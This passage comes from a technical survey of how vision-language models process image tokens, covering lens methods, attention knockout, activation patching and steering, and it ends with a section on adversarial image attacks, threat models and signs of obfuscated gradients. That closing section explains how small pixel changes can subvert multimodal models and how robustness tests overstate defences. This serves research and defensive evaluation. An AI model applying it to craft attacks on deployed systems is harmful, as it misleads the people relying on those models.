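Visual tokens then change little on the way. In the nine models with frozen language models, text tokens often had a cosine below 0.4 with their own input embedding by layer 4, while visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. Vector length helps to explain this. Visual tokens are longer than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100, and each block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so its update doesn't grow to match. If a block adds an update of length $u$ at right angles to a vector of length $r$, the cosine between the old and new vectors is

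$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+u^2}}.$$

That is 0.71 when the two lengths are equal, but 0.995 when the vector is ten times longer than the update.

Fan and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 by shrinking the projected visual tokens to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed the visual tokens much as they change text tokens, and the model understood images less well. They also trained versions in which visual tokens skip the first layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, slightly above the original model's 52.7, but 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. For this model at least, the first few layers do little useful processing of the image.

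This may be less true when developers train the language model thoroughly on images. In Qwen2-VL-7B, input tokens matched layer 4, and by the last layers their cosine similarity to their own input had dropped to 0.10.

### A sparse autoencoder gives a different answer

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

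$$x \approx \hat x = b + \sum_k f_k d_k,$$

where most of the strengths $f_k$ are zero. Each direction $d_k$ tends to correspond to a recognisable feature of the text, and researchers can attach a description to it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, through a single trained matrix. The language model stayed frozen, so they could apply autoencoders that Google had already trained on its text activations.

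In each layer, they measured how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the $N$ visual tokens,

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i^l - \hat x_i^l \rVert^2,$$

and how many features it needed. For 1,000 examples, they also had GPT-4o check whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched the image. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the early layers and become language-like only later.

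That seems to contradict LatentLens, which finds interpretable tokens from the input onwards, but the methods compare different things. The autoencoder for layer 2 has learned to rebuild only layer-2 text representations. If a visual token in layer 2 resembles text from layer 12, the autoencoder will rebuild it badly, while LatentLens will find the match. The error $E_l$ also grows with the square of a vector's length, which raises it for visual tokens with long vectors. The two results also come from different models, and no one seems to have run both methods on the same one.

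The two studies do agree that visual tokens differ from text tokens in the language model's first layers. A developer who wants to improve the connection could therefore feed the image in at a later layer, as Fan and colleagues did.

### What text positions can retrieve

Text positions get information from an image position only through its keys and values. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined the keys and values directly in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and two other models. They tested whether the values alone could outline objects or match points between two pictures, rather than looking for words.

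The best values in LLaVA-OneVision outperformed the projected tokens on all six tests. The score for matching points between pictures of similar objects rose from 36.9 to 46.1, so the language model adds something to the visual information it receives. These are the best results over all heads and layers, and a typical head does worse. The ability to outline objects peaked at layers 14–15 and then fell steeply. The original SigLIP encoder, before its further training for LLaVA-OneVision, still outperformed the best values on three of the tests.

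The values also contain information that the model fails to use. One benchmark task asks which of two pictures shares the art style of a third. The model answered 53.8% correctly, barely better than guessing. Choosing the picture whose average value vector was closer to the third's gave the right answer in about 81% of cases, and in 33.3% of cases this method was right while the model was wrong. The method doesn't require understanding the question, so the model could be failing either to interpret the task or to retrieve the information.

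Some attention keys hardly vary from image to image. When Liu, Kamath and colleagues blocked text positions from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, the model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking them in early layers made the model much worse.

### Redundant tokens

Fan and colleagues found whole visual tokens that barely depend on the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they sort visual tokens into three groups:

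- Sink tokens are nearly identical in every image. Some have unusually long vectors in the encoder, and others attract a lot of attention in the language model.
- Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, are also nearly the same across images, but they attract little attention.
- Alive tokens, about 60%, differ with the image.

Removing the sinks left the average benchmark score almost unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7 before. Removing the dead tokens raised it to 53.7, mainly because the model got better at locating objects. Removing the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, lowered it to 50.1. Neo and colleagues likewise found that LLaVA-1.5 lost only 5% of its descriptions without the long-vector tokens, which some researchers had thought stored a summary of the whole image.

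This redundancy probably comes from the CLIP encoder. According to the supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, LLaVA-1.5-13B has the same repetitive groups, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL don't, so an analyst can't assume that 40% of a newer model's visual tokens are disposable.

Fan and colleagues claim more broadly that most tasks don't need the language model to process visual tokens at all. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which either attention or the feed-forward blocks no longer updated the image positions. General question answering barely changed, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 in one version and to 50.6 in the other. The main text attributes the larger drop to removing the attention updates, but the supplement lists the same numbers for removing the feed-forward updates. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment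 shows only that locating objects depends on processing visual tokens inside the language model.

### When resemblance to text hides visual detail

The lenses treat resemblance to text as a sign that a token is meaningful. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that too much resemblance is harmful. They computed the principal components of caption embeddings, the directions along which text vectors vary most. The leading components were almost the same for every set of captions they tried, so these components seem to reflect language in general more than any particular content. Visual tokens also lay heavily along these components.

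To remove this part, they subtract a visual token's projection onto the first $k$ components:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v-m)\cdot c_i\big)\,c_i,$$

where $m$ is the mean of the text vectors and $c_i$ is the $i$-th component. A simple linear classifier then found it easier to tell from the visual tokens which of 80 kinds of object were in the photograph, in every layer.

Subtraction can't add information about the image, so the classifier's improvement means the details were already there but were harder to pick out beside a few large components. That fits with masking, though the language model may not have the same difficulty as the classifier.

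The captions give more direct evidence. With the components removed, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell from 35.2% to 29.8%. The share of present objects that LLaVA mentioned also fell slightly, from 77.9% to 75.1%, so part of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. Qwen2.5-VL had no such drop. On POPE, both models improved by only about one point.

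Saini and colleagues therefore give a reason for caution with any lens based on similarity. A visual token may lie close to text partly because of directions that all text shares, which carry no information about the patch.

### Discrete visual tokens

Nearly all of these results come from projected tokens, and there are few lens results for models with discrete visual tokens. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports one for Chameleon. The model's activations for images aligned with those for their captions, but the logit lens favoured the correct object labels in only one middle layer, where the margin was not statistically significant. The same tests gave clear results for LLaVA. There seems to be no comparable work on Emu3, and Krojer and colleagues leave natively multimodal models to future research.

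The lenses would also need some adapting. In Emu3, a code has the same input vector wherever it occurs, so an analyst could find the nearest words for all 32,768 codes once and reuse the list for every image. These words may not be very informative, because the tokeniser learned the codes by reconstructing pixels.

In later layers, as the model prepares to predict the next image code, the logit lens will probably rank image codes above words unless the analyst restricts it to the text part of the vocabulary. Serra and colleagues also found that image and text activations stay further apart in Chameleon and Emu3 than in models built on a text-only language model. If a lens produces no fitting words for the visual tokens in a model like Chameleon or Emu3, those tokens may still hold plenty of information, represented differently from text.

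## Testing where image information passes to text

A lens shows what a visual token resembles, but the model may never use that content. To test whether it does, an analyst has to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes. The two main methods are attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions, and activation patching, which replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another.

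### Blocking attention

Attention knockout takes two runs on the same image and prompt, one normal and one with some connections blocked. If $S$ is the set of positions to hide and $T$ the set of positions that may no longer read them, the analyst adds a mask to the attention scores $s_{ij}$:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + m_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

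Masking a position sets its score to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. If a head has weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first position raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax would leave them at 0.24 and 0.09, so the head's update would usually be much smaller. *What's in the Image?* uses masking, while Serra and colleagues describe setting weights to zero, so their results may not be exactly comparable.

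The analyst then compares the two runs' scores on a task. Blocking a connection in every layer tests whether the model needs it, and blocking it only from layer $l$ onwards tests whether the information has already passed through it before layer $l$. Indirect paths stay open in both cases, so if the answer can't attend to the image but the question can, the answer can still get visual information from the question.

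### Replacing activations

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in the feature being studied, such as photographs of a hippopotamus and a jaguar, each paired with the same prompt.

1. Run the model on the jaguar and store the activation at a chosen position and layer.
2. Run it on the hippopotamus, replace the activation at the same place with the stored one, and let the later layers continue.
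3. Compare the output with those of the two unpatched runs.

Serra and colleagues measure the overlap between the patched run's word probabilities $q$ and the jaguar run's probabilities $p$:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_v \min(q_v, p_v).$$

Suppose the jaguar run gives "jaguar" a probability of 0.9 and some third word 0.1. If the patched run gives "jaguar" 0.7, "hippopotamus" 0.2 and the third word 0.1, the overlap is 0.7 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8.

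### Why damage can look like evidence

A knockout can lower a score even if the blocked positions carried nothing the model needed. The later layers learned to process the activations that occurred in training, and a vector missing a large part of its usual input may be unlike any of them. The model may then write nonsense. Patching carries less of this risk because the inserted vector comes from an actual run of the model, although mixing two runs can also produce unusual activations.

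The opposite mistake is also possible. A model may have two copies of the same information, so removing one changes nothing.

Random controls help with the first problem. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, switched off the 93 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attend most selectively to writing in pictures. Accuracy at reading text fell by 8.2 points, while accuracy at counting objects rose by 5.0. When they instead switched off 93 random heads, reading fell by 2.1 points and counting by 6.8, averaged over ten draws. The loss in reading was therefore mostly specific to the chosen heads. If switching off the chosen heads had lowered counting by six points, that would have been little evidence of a specific role in counting, since switching off random heads lowers it by about as much.

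Running the model without images also provides a baseline for interventions that remove visual information. Lee and colleagues connected the text-only model GLM 5.2 to a vision encoder. The combined model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, with the images and 42.3% without them, so an intervention that removed all visual information could still leave about three quarters of its score. On one task, judging which of two surfaces is lighter, the model scored 14 points higher without the picture.

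### Chameleon's end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues used both methods to compare Chameleon and Emu3 with LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. All six models use a special end-of-image token to mark where the image ends and text resumes. In Chameleon, and to a lesser degree in Emu3, most of the visual information that reaches the text passes through this token, which the researchers call a narrow gate. In the other four models, visual information reaches the text through many image positions.

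They first measured how far apart image and text activations lie, using 10,000 captioned photographs. The median cosine similarity between the two stayed below 0.10 in every layer of Chameleon. It started at about 0.2 in both Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision, then fell to 0 in Emu3 and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision. They also grouped the activations into clusters and scored how well the clusters separated images from text, with 1 meaning that no cluster contained both. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 throughout, while LLaVA-OneVision fell from almost 1 to about 0.6. Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U behaved like LLaVA-OneVision.

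To see where text positions look, Serra and colleagues showed the models 10,000 photographs of animals, each followed by "This animal is a". With $e$ for the position of the end-of-image token and $H$ for the number of heads, the share of attention that position $j$ receives in layer $l$ is

$$f_j^l = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{1}{H} \sum_{h} \sum_{i > e} \alpha_{ij}^{l,h},$$

where $C$ makes the shares sum to one over the image and its end marker. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40–50% in layers 2 to 6 and at least 15–20% in the second half of the network. But the last image token received 66–86% in the middle and final layers, and the 32nd image token also stood out in a few layers. In Emu3, the end-of-image token received more than 30–40% after layer 10, and a few tokens that give the image's size took 10–40% in many layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the end-of-image token never received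 more than about 20%.

Going by attention alone, one would pick Chameleon's last image token as the gate. Serra and colleagues therefore also tested what each token contains. For each of $n$ photographs, they found the $k = 30$ others with the most similar activations at a given position and counted how many showed the same kind of animal. With $m_i^l$ for that count for photograph $i$ in layer $l$, the neighbourhood overlap is the average share of matching neighbours:

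$$\chi^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i^l}{k}.$$

With 100 equally common animals, chance would give a score of about 0.01. The end-of-image token scored above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B, meaning that at least 12 of its 30 neighbours matched, and above 0.25 in Emu3. The last image token, the 32nd token and the size tokens stayed near zero despite receiving a lot of attention. Chameleon's ordinary image positions had some information about the animal in early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the ordinary image positions stayed above 0.4, and the end-of-image token fell below 0.1.

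### What each model loses

These measurements don't show what the models actually use, so Serra and colleagues ran knockouts on 2,000 examples from each dataset. They blocked text positions from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the image positions before it. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 and, for captions of COCO photographs, a score for how closely the wording matches human captions.

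| Model | VQAv2, nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image positions blocked | COCO, nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
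| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Chameleon-7B loses half its accuracy on questions and nearly all its captioning ability when text can't attend to the end-of-image token. Blocking text from attending to all 1,024 image positions does less harm, because the end-of-image token can still attend to them and pass the information on. LLaVA-OneVision's performance barely changes when its end-of-image token is blocked, but collapses when its image positions are.

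The paper describes Emu3 as just like Chameleon, but its results are less clear. On VQAv2, Emu3 scores lower when the image positions are blocked (0.42) than when the end-of-image token is blocked (0.48). Questions may depend on small details that a single token can't hold, while a caption needs only the gist. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the Emu3 model they tested, partly on VQAv2 and COCO training examples, which could have changed how image information passes to text.

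LLaVA-OneVision and Janus score zero on VQAv2 after the knockout, which suggests that it stopped them from giving sensible answers at all. VQAv2 contains many yes-or-no questions, so a model that had only lost access to the image would still get some right, as Pixtral and VILA-U do.

Blocking the 32nd image token didn't change Chameleon-7B's score, so the attention that token receives isn't important. Blocking the last image token lowered the model's captioning score from 0.48 to 0.32, about three quarters of the loss from blocking every image position. The same block made almost no difference in Chameleon-34B. Serra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no special token matters except the end-of-image token. Chameleon-7B's score may have dropped because the last token contains details other than the kind of animal, or because the heads that normally put most of their weight on it malfunction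 without it.

Janus shows why the knockout was necessary. Its end-of-image token contains a lot of information about the animal from the earliest layers, but blocking the token changes nothing.

### Swapping the end-of-image token

Patching gives stronger evidence, because damaging the model might stop it from answering "hippopotamus" but would be unlikely to make it answer "jaguar". Serra and colleagues chose ten pairs of animals, with 100 photographs of each animal. They took the end-of-image activation from a photograph of one animal and inserted it while the model processed a photograph of the other.

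Making the swap after about the first third of the network made the new animal's name more probable than the original's in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The overlap between the word probabilities after the swap and those for the new animal peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The same swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

These tests used 20 hand-picked kinds of animal and essentially one prompt. They show that the token determines which main object Chameleon and Emu3 identify, but they don't show that it carries information about colours, positions or small text.

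### Possible causes of the narrow gate

Serra and colleagues propose three causes that may work together:

- Chameleon and Emu3 have to generate both images and text, which may encourage separate representations for each.
- They were trained from scratch, whereas a model built on a text-only one inherits representations suited to text.
- Their VQ-GAN codes describe local detail, so the model has to build its own summary of the image before text can use it.

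VILA-U quantises its image features, trains on predicting the resulting codes and generates images, yet its performance doesn't drop when its end-of-image token is blocked. So neither discrete visual tokens nor image generation alone produces the single-token route. But VILA-U differs from Chameleon in both remaining respects, since it started from LLaMA-2 and its codes come from features already aligned with language.

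No model in the study separates those two causes. A text-only model adapted to VQ-GAN codes would, and so would a model trained from scratch on codes with more meaning. Until someone tests one of these, the evidence does not fully support the claim that the gate is a structural consequence of this kind of training.

The architecture doesn't force image information to reach text through the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking text from attending to that token. Performance with the token blocked rose close to normal, and performance without blocking stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not remove the dependence on the token. The models can therefore learn to use their image positions directly from few examples.

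Serra and colleagues also suggest that the gate is a weak point, because a small change to one token could alter the whole answer. They didn't test this with altered images. They edited activations inside the network directly, while an attacker who controls only the pixels would need a change that survives the image tokeniser and shifts the end-of-image activation as intended.

### Summaries at the question's positions

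Projected-token models have no such gate, but their text positions can also store a summary of the image. For *What's in the Image?*, researchers at the Weizmann Institute asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. The request made up less than 5% of the tokens in the sequence but received over 60% of the attention from the words of the description.

The researchers then ran knockouts and had a language model compare the objects in the new description with those in the original. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original) and recall (the share of the original's objects that the new one still mentions):

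$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In one case, the model kept three of nine objects and invented three, so precision was 0.50, recall 0.33 and F1 0.40.

The average F1 was also 0.4 when the description's tokens couldn't attend to the image in any layer. The model still named prominent objects and some spatial relations, and that information can only have come through the request's positions. When the researchers instead blocked the request from attending to the image, F1 was zero, even though the description's tokens could still attend to every image position. They conclude that the model needs the summary. They may well be right, but F1 could also have fallen to zero because the block put the request's positions in a state that never occurred in training.

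Blocking access to the image from layer 40 of 80 onwards made little difference. When the model could access the image only in the middle quarter of its layers, its descriptions stayed close to the originals. Specific details came straight from the image, and the words for an object attended mainly to the patches showing it.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, also find two routes for image information by patching. In one, the information moves directly from the image positions to the final position in later layers. In the other, it passes through the text first.

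### When the picture contradicts expectations

A picture of a blue banana conflicts with what a model has learned about bananas. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 493 such pictures. To find which positions the answer depends on, they stored activations from a run with a yellow banana and inserted them while the model processed the blue one. They did this for nine of the models, with 100 pictures each.

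Replacing the activations at every position in one layer changed 60–84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour. The paper presents this as proof that the chosen layer plays a causal role, but the result was close to guaranteed. In any layer, replacing all the activations from a picture of a blue banana with those from a picture of a yellow one leaves later layers with no information about the blue banana, so the model must predict the same next word as it does for the yellow one.

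The partial replacements are more informative:

| Model | All positions | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68% | 67% | 0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84% | 84% | 0% |

Replacing only the last position, the usual method for text-only models, changed 0–1% of answers. So in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer still depends on the image positions almost halfway through the network.

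When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced only the text positions, the image positions still held the blue banana, and later layers could read the colour from there. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that text positions have no causal effect. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing both text and image positions raised the share of changed answers by 25 percentage points over replacing image positions alone, so the text positions must have held some of the colour information too. The same problem of two copies explains most of the apparent conflict with *What's in the Image?*.

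### Which layers do the work

Another way to compare layers is to replace their processing of the image with an average. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) ran a model on 100 examples and recorded the average output of each weight matrix at image positions. They then replaced the real outputs with these averages in one layer, then in two, and so on, starting from the first layer or the last.

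Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT tolerated this replacement at image positions in many early and late layers, but not in the middle ones (roughly layers 14 to 21 in the Qwen model). The same replacement at text positions did harm in almost every layer.

This procedure removes new processing but not the image. The projected tokens stay in the residual stream, and each layer adds the same vector to all of them rather than a token-specific one. The results therefore fit well with Fan and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5's first few layers do little useful work on the image. *What's in the Image?* also points to the middle layers, so the results are broadly consistent across three models and two methods.

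Chowdhury and colleagues use the same averages to save computation. They pick the layers that can be skipped while losing at most 3% of accuracy on 100 validation examples. Across four models, this kept around 94% of the original accuracy with 55% less computation, but accuracy on some tasks fell by much more than 3%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 60.1% to 52.4% on TextVQA, but only from 84.8% to 83.1% on POPE. One hundred examples seem too few to identify layers that are safe to skip, and reading text may depend on more layers than recognising objects does.

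### Where writing in pictures enters

Steinberg and Gal looked for the layers that vision-language models rely on to read text in images. They took 315 photographs containing signs, labels or screens, made copies with the writing painted out, and computed the difference in activations between the originals and the copies. A few directions accounted for most of the difference, and in layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction explained 72.9% of the variance. They then removed those directions from the residual stream at all positions, much as Saini and colleagues removed the directions that all text shares.

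The table shows how deep in the network the most damaging layer was and how many points of accuracy the model lost there. EgoTextVQA contains everyday scenes, OCRBench contains many styles of text, and InfoVQA contains infographics.

| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50% deep, −69.6 | 83% deep, −30.8 | 11% deep, −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93% deep, −62.4 | 93% deep, −20.0 | 93% deep, −72.0 |
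| Phi-4-multimodal | 25% deep, −44.3 | 3% deep, −4.0 | 31% deep, −18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6% deep, −75.3 | 6% deep, −69.0 | 49% deep, −29.0 |

Directions from one dataset also impaired reading on the others, which suggests that the models represent different kinds of writing in partly the same way. That result seems solid, except that the effect on Phi-4-multimodal in OCRBench was small.

Steinberg and Gal's claim about architecture is weaker. They propose that text read from an image enters at middle depth in models that add image features at several layers, as Qwen3-VL does, and early in models that add them only at the input. But the most damaging layer in Qwen3-VL-4B varies by dataset, from 11% to 83% of the way through the model. Qwen3-VL adds its extra features in the first three layers, so they can't directly explain a peak at layer 18. The pattern may reflect how these models were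 trained.

The intervention's effect on other tasks also matters. Removing five directions in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B raised counting accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7% and lowered accuracy on spatial questions by only two points. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing a single direction in layer 2 lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2% to 25.0%. That direction evidently does much more than carry text, so the 75-point loss in reading doesn't show where reading in particular takes place.

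### Steering at image positions

An analyst can also add a direction to the image positions instead of replacing what is there. Lee and colleagues did this in GLM 5.2. For a word such as "cat", they computed how a small change in layer $l$ would affect the word's final score, averaged over 23 images:

$$v_{\text{cat}}^{l} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,(x_{\text{final}} \cdot U_{\text{cat}})}{\partial x^{l}}\right],$$

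where $U_{\text{cat}}$ is the word's column in the output vocabulary matrix. The direction points the way the activation would have to move to make "cat" more likely, and it takes account of everything the remaining layers do. It also works as a lens. On a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens matched the dog's patches to "grass" until the middle layers, while these directions matched them to "dog" by layer 12 of 78.

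Lee and colleagues then showed the model 12 photographs of dogs and added the "cat" direction to the patches showing the dog, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the activations there. They tested each photograph at two layers. "Cat" overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of the 24 cases, and the model's written answers also changed. The model still gave the dog's correct colour in 11 of 12 cases, so the change was fairly selective.

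In the control tests, random directions, the word's own column from the output matrix, and the average difference between cat and dog activations each changed at most one case. Adding the "cat" direction at the question's positions changed none, so the effect depends on altering the image's representation.

The method failed on three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, that Lee and colleagues had connected to the same encoder. These models answered the same questions correctly, but steering changed at most 1 of 12 answers at any strength. The models also differ in family and training, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that size is the reason. A model that answers correctly therefore may not respond to this kind of steering.

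### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Models seem to give some wrong answers even when they contain the right information. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations a tenth of the way through each network, and these could already distinguish the colours quite well. The classifiers did almost equally well whether the model went on to name the colour in the picture or the expected one.

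The models followed the picture at rates from 58% (InternVL2-8B) to 96% (LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B). Among the seven smaller models, this rate correlated strongly with the gap between the two colours' scores in the last layer (rank correlation 0.85), but only weakly with how much the activations for a blue and a yellow banana differed in earlier layers (0.20). The first correlation is expected, because the last layer's scores determine the model's answer.

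Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried steering the models towards the picture's colour. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and the best results came from early layers. InternVL2-8B gained the most, with steering correcting 14 of 293 answers and making three right answers wrong. These figures are for the best of five layers in each model, so they may be slightly optimistic.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate how common such errors are. They asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the object's patches in every layer and measured how highly the right word ranked among the alternatives. They then used a small classifier on these rankings to determine whether the visual tokens contained the right answer, and another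 classifier to determine whether they contained the object.

By this measure, the information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The classifiers can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound. With $M = 1$ when the classifiers find the information and $M_-$ for their result after the object has been blurred or partly covered, the true share of such errors is at least

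$$1 - \frac{P(M = 0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_- = 0 \mid \text{error})}.$$

The blurred pictures are meant to show how often the classifiers correctly find nothing when there is little to find. The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA-NeXT and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. The LLaVA-NeXT bound implies that the classifiers found nothing in about 69% of the blurred cases, since 0.156 divided by 0.69 is about 0.225, or 1 − 0.775. The bounds depend on the assumption that the classifiers find nothing at least as often when the information is truly missing as they do in the blurred pictures.

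The classifiers also have an easier task than the model. They receive the object's outline from human annotations and choose from a fixed list of colours, materials or shapes, while the model has to locate the object itself and could answer with any word. Some of the information the paper counts as unused may therefore be hard for the model to find.

One intervention does support the paper's account. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's region, this corrected errors twice as often if the classifiers had found the information as if they hadn't. So at least some of these errors arise between the image positions and the answer, and a better vision encoder alone might not fix them.

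## Testing whether small image changes alter the tokens and the answer

The experiments in the last section changed activations inside the network, but an attacker usually controls only the image. A robustness test measures how often small pixel changes chosen to cause errors alter the model's answer. Readers can interpret the result only if they know what the tester could access, how much the pixels could change, and how thoroughly the tester searched for harmful changes.

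### Access, goal and budget

A threat model states what an attacker knows, wants and may change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights as well as the defence. Only the outcome of random choices during the test is hidden from the attacker. In a black-box setting, the attacker usually can't see inside the model and must rely on its outputs.

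These labels don't always mean the same thing. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the weights and gradients but doesn't know that the user randomly transforms each image first. A description of the attacker's access is a safer guide than the label.

A tester may also have access to only the image tokeniser, or to both the tokeniser and the language model. Testing the tokeniser alone takes less compute, and the altered images can affect every model that uses it, but an end-to-end test usually produces more damaging images.

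An attack can aim for any wrong answer (untargeted) or one particular output (targeted). Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a model that resists them may still fail on untargeted ones.

The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel value can change. An ordinary colour image stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets every value move by at most four levels, or 1.6% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. Any number of values may change. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and with nine options for each, about $10^{187{,}600}$ different images fall within the budget, which is too many to test them all.

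### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model answers correctly. Robust accuracy counts an input only if the model answers correctly for every change within the budget. With $f$ for the model, $y_i$ for the correct answer to input $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ for the budget,

$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

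where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. Making no change is always allowed, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. It also can't rise when the budget grows.

A tester finds only some of the harmful image changes, so the measured robustness is an upper limit on the model's true robustness. A weaker test misses more of these changes and overstates robustness by more.

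In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the UniTok tokeniser to resist attacks and connected it to a language model. The model averaged 59.1% on clean images across three question-answering sets. With image changes of up to 2/255, it still averaged 59.1% when the attack used only the tokeniser, but 47.1% when the attack used the whole model. Testing only the first attack would have missed this drop.

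The attacks in the tokeniser-only tests may not have found the most damaging image changes. For the three versions of UniTok with the strongest training, accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255 was identical in 17 of 18 comparisons. If doubling the budget makes no difference, the search has probably got stuck. On ImageNet, one version scored 61.7% under attack and 58.3% on clean images, which can't happen if both scores use the same images and the attack finds the worst change to each.

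Athalye and colleagues list this and four other signs that a defence has hidden the gradient (the information about which way to change the pixels) without removing the weakness:

- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.
- Even an unlimited budget doesn't make every attack succeed.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
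- Random sampling finds harmful changes that gradient-based tests miss.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks designed for each defence broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

But the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the five signs miss some cases of hidden gradients. A tester still has to design the strongest test they can for the particular defence.

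### Why small changes can have large effects

Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can adjust nearly 200,000 of them, each by an amount too small to see. Text doesn't allow such small changes because it comes in separate tokens.

Such changes can add up. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder begins by computing weighted sums of the 588 colour values in each patch. If the weights are similar in size, random changes mostly cancel, typically shifting a sum by about $\sqrt{588} \approx 24$ times the effect of one change, whereas changes that all push the sum the same way shift it by 588 times that effect. Later layers can amplify this difference. A model can therefore cope with random noise and still fail on an adversarial image with changes of the same size.

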